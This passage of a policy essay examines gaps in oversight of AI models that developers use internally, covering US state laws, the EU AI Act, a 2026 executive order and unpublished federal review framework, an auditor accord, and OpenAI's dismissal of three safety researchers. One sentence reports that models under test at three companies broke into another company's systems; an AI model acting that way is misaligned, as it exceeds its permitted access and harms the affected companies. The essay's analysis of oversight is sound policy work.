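Kwon and Casper found three gaps that can leave an internal model without oversight. One is unclear scope. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Ten engineers trying out a model for a week probably wouldn't count and a whole company relying on it for a year probably would, but the developer decides the cases in between.

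The European rules are also unclear about models that companies use internally. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a developer places on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think the Act therefore covers most models that companies use internally. But they also conclude that regulators won't get detailed reports on these models, because the reports are due only when a model goes on the market. If the recital helps determine which models the Act covers, it might also help determine when reports are due, but nobody has tested this.

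Another gap is that the rules are written as if a model stays the same between assessments. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code, connecting it to more tools and letting it direct other models. Each change can look too small to report, but by March the model may be able to do things that the January assessment did not cover. The EU code handles this somewhat better than the state laws because extra tools or computing time can trigger a new assessment, but the developer still decides whether a change is material.

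The last gap is that regulators lack information about internal models, which don't leave the traces that released models do, such as user complaints, press coverage and outside research. Regulators need to know about a model to establish that they have authority over it, but they can't compel the developer to tell them about it until they have established that authority. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, which would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, though officials would first have to know which developer to ask.

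New York requires large developers to register and publishes their names, which addresses part of this problem. It is the easier part, because few companies can afford to train a leading model and regulators could probably list most of them already. But regulators don't know which models those companies are using, and registration doesn't reveal this. They would learn more if developers sent a short notice whenever staff began relying on a model above a certain level of ability.

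Any such trigger has a drawback. A rule based on what a model does for the company would cover the right models, but regulators would have to rely on the company's account of that use. A rule requiring a report once a company uses a set amount of computing to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover a large harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries accept much closer inspection. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

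### The federal government's unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a way for developers to show unreleased models to the US government. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. A developer may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help officials choose those partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

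Officials have good reasons to keep such a test secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published one. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer may learn little about how officials reached their decision and has limited means to challenge it. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman observes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

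Officials discussed the resulting framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drew some of its terms from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

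Companies reportedly submit models when they are almost ready to launch. If so, the government may learn nothing about a model that a company never intends to release, and it would learn late about some others. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, for example. A 30-day review before then would have started on 8 March, twelve days after staff began using the model. During the review, a company would reportedly have to limit its own employees' access. This would restrict internal use more directly than any of the three laws does, but for at most 30 days and only at companies that volunteer.

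Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, went to court for the records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office argued, among other grounds, that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the office's arguments.

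According to the list of withheld records, the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners about five weeks before the framework was finished.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the partners' names secret, since they come from confidential customer lists, but the case for keeping the basic rules secret is weaker. An attacker would learn very little from a deadline or a definition of "state-of-the-art", but a small company needs both to know whether it can take part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, accepted that some portions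 might have to stay secret but asked for the standards and procedures. They warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House's other agreement relies on auditors. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Trump posted the text on Truth Social. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

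The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in a post on X on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that none of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish anything.

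An outside auditor could close some of the information gap, because he would have a reason to look at internal models. But under the accord he judges a company's controls and reports to the company's own directors. He could find that a company guards a secret model very well, and nobody else outside the company would learn that the model exists. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves it unclear what happens to a company that ignores it. The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

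### What companies do on their own

Kwon and Casper worry that an internal model may come into everyday use without any clear point at which someone has to approve it. A company can set such points itself, as OpenAI did in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 after its pause in training. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

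OpenAI conducts the reviews internally, so outsiders have to trust it to do them properly. SB 53 could give the reviews some legal force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If OpenAI includes the reviews in its framework, skipping one would be a violation. The company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

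Other developers voluntarily disclose some information about their internal models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nolan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed that a model under test broke into another company's systems. Such reports help outsiders, but each company chooses what to measure and when to publish, so outsiders may have no competitor's figure to compare with Anthropic's 26%.

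### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators get some of their information from a company's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI was partly about what staff may tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

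The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and OpenAI's policies. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still pass on something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule too strictly. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less.

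SB 53 offers little protection for this kind of conversation. It forbids retaliation against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, but only if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Outside evaluators aren't on that list. Other California whistleblower law still applies, and exactly what the three told METR isn't public, so this doesn't settle their case. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions in New York's law.

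The law also leaves evaluators dependent on the developer. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, and its public reports must state how involved they were. But the company doesn't have to give them its best internal model or answer their questions. An evaluator who learns that staff are using a stronger model than the one he is testing could at least warn readers that his results are out of date. If staff are afraid to tell him, he may present an old limit as the current one.

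### When only the government knows

Telling the government can protect people who never hear the details. A small bank, for example, doesn't need to know which secret model found a software flaw if the fix arrives in time. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

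The NSA, which decides which models the framework covers, also breaks into foreign systems. The order mentions restrictions on how the government may use the models it receives but leaves their terms to the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency may use a covered model to search foreign software for flaws, or what it must do with any it finds. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which covers individual flaws, does have a published charter.

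Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge, with its work open to public scrutiny. That would reduce the conflict of interest, though the agency would probably still need the NSA's help to judge a model's hacking ability. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also objects to the present arrangement, telling Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The order forbids compulsory licensing, but a company might still find it hard to refuse a voluntary review if its customers come to expect government approval.

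Foreign defenders are told the least. The order is about American systems, and a water company in Portugal has no right to information from an American clearinghouse. Small American firms may also miss out, because the trusted partners come from AI developers' customer lists, and a firm that has never bought from a developer seems unlikely to be on one.

Governments can reach defenders with a public warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. It called for a response from whole organisations and society as a whole (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the basic danger was already known. The warning's main value may have been its source, since a director who dismisses an AI company's announcement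 as marketing may take his own government more seriously.

A warning like this gives attackers almost no useful information, but it doesn't help defenders decide what to do first. Suppose a company needs nine months to switch from installing fixes monthly to installing them daily. If "months away" means eleven months, the company has time to do this properly, but if it means three, the company needs emergency measures for its most exposed systems now. The governments could have narrowed that range without naming a model, for example by publishing the earliest date they considered plausible.

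### The developers' case against telling more people

Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is the risk of theft. A foreign government that stole an internal model could use it for espionage or to train cheaper models of its own, and spies could learn where to look from public reports about the model. But this risk doesn't justify developers withholding information from their own government. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that companies can't defend these models against a state without government help, and warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about the models than American leaders do.

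How much a disclosure helps a thief depends on what it contains. A thief wants the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A statement that staff began using a stronger model in March helps him much less, and a capable intelligence service probably already assumes this about every leading developer. Giving officials access to the model itself is riskier because more people could then steal or leak it.

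Misuse is a similar concern, because announcing a dangerous ability can prompt others to look for it, as with the cryptographic findings. This justifies leaving out methods, and sometimes the name of the affected system. It is a weaker reason for hiding a model's overall level of ability, since defenders can use that information to plan and attackers can't do much with it.

The commercial objection is that evaluation results and details of internal use can show competitors where a company is heading, and information given to regulators may leak or become public through open-records laws. SB 53 already allows for this by keeping the summaries confidential and letting developers remove trade secrets from published documents, if they explain the omission as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Kwon and Casper note that other industries give regulators detailed information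 without revealing it to competitors.

Secrecy can also hide poor security. Isolating a model from the internet and watching for disloyal staff cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to do less than it should. If the model is stolen, part of the harm falls on everyone the thief then uses it to attack. A regulator who receives only a summary can't check beforehand whether the protection is adequate.
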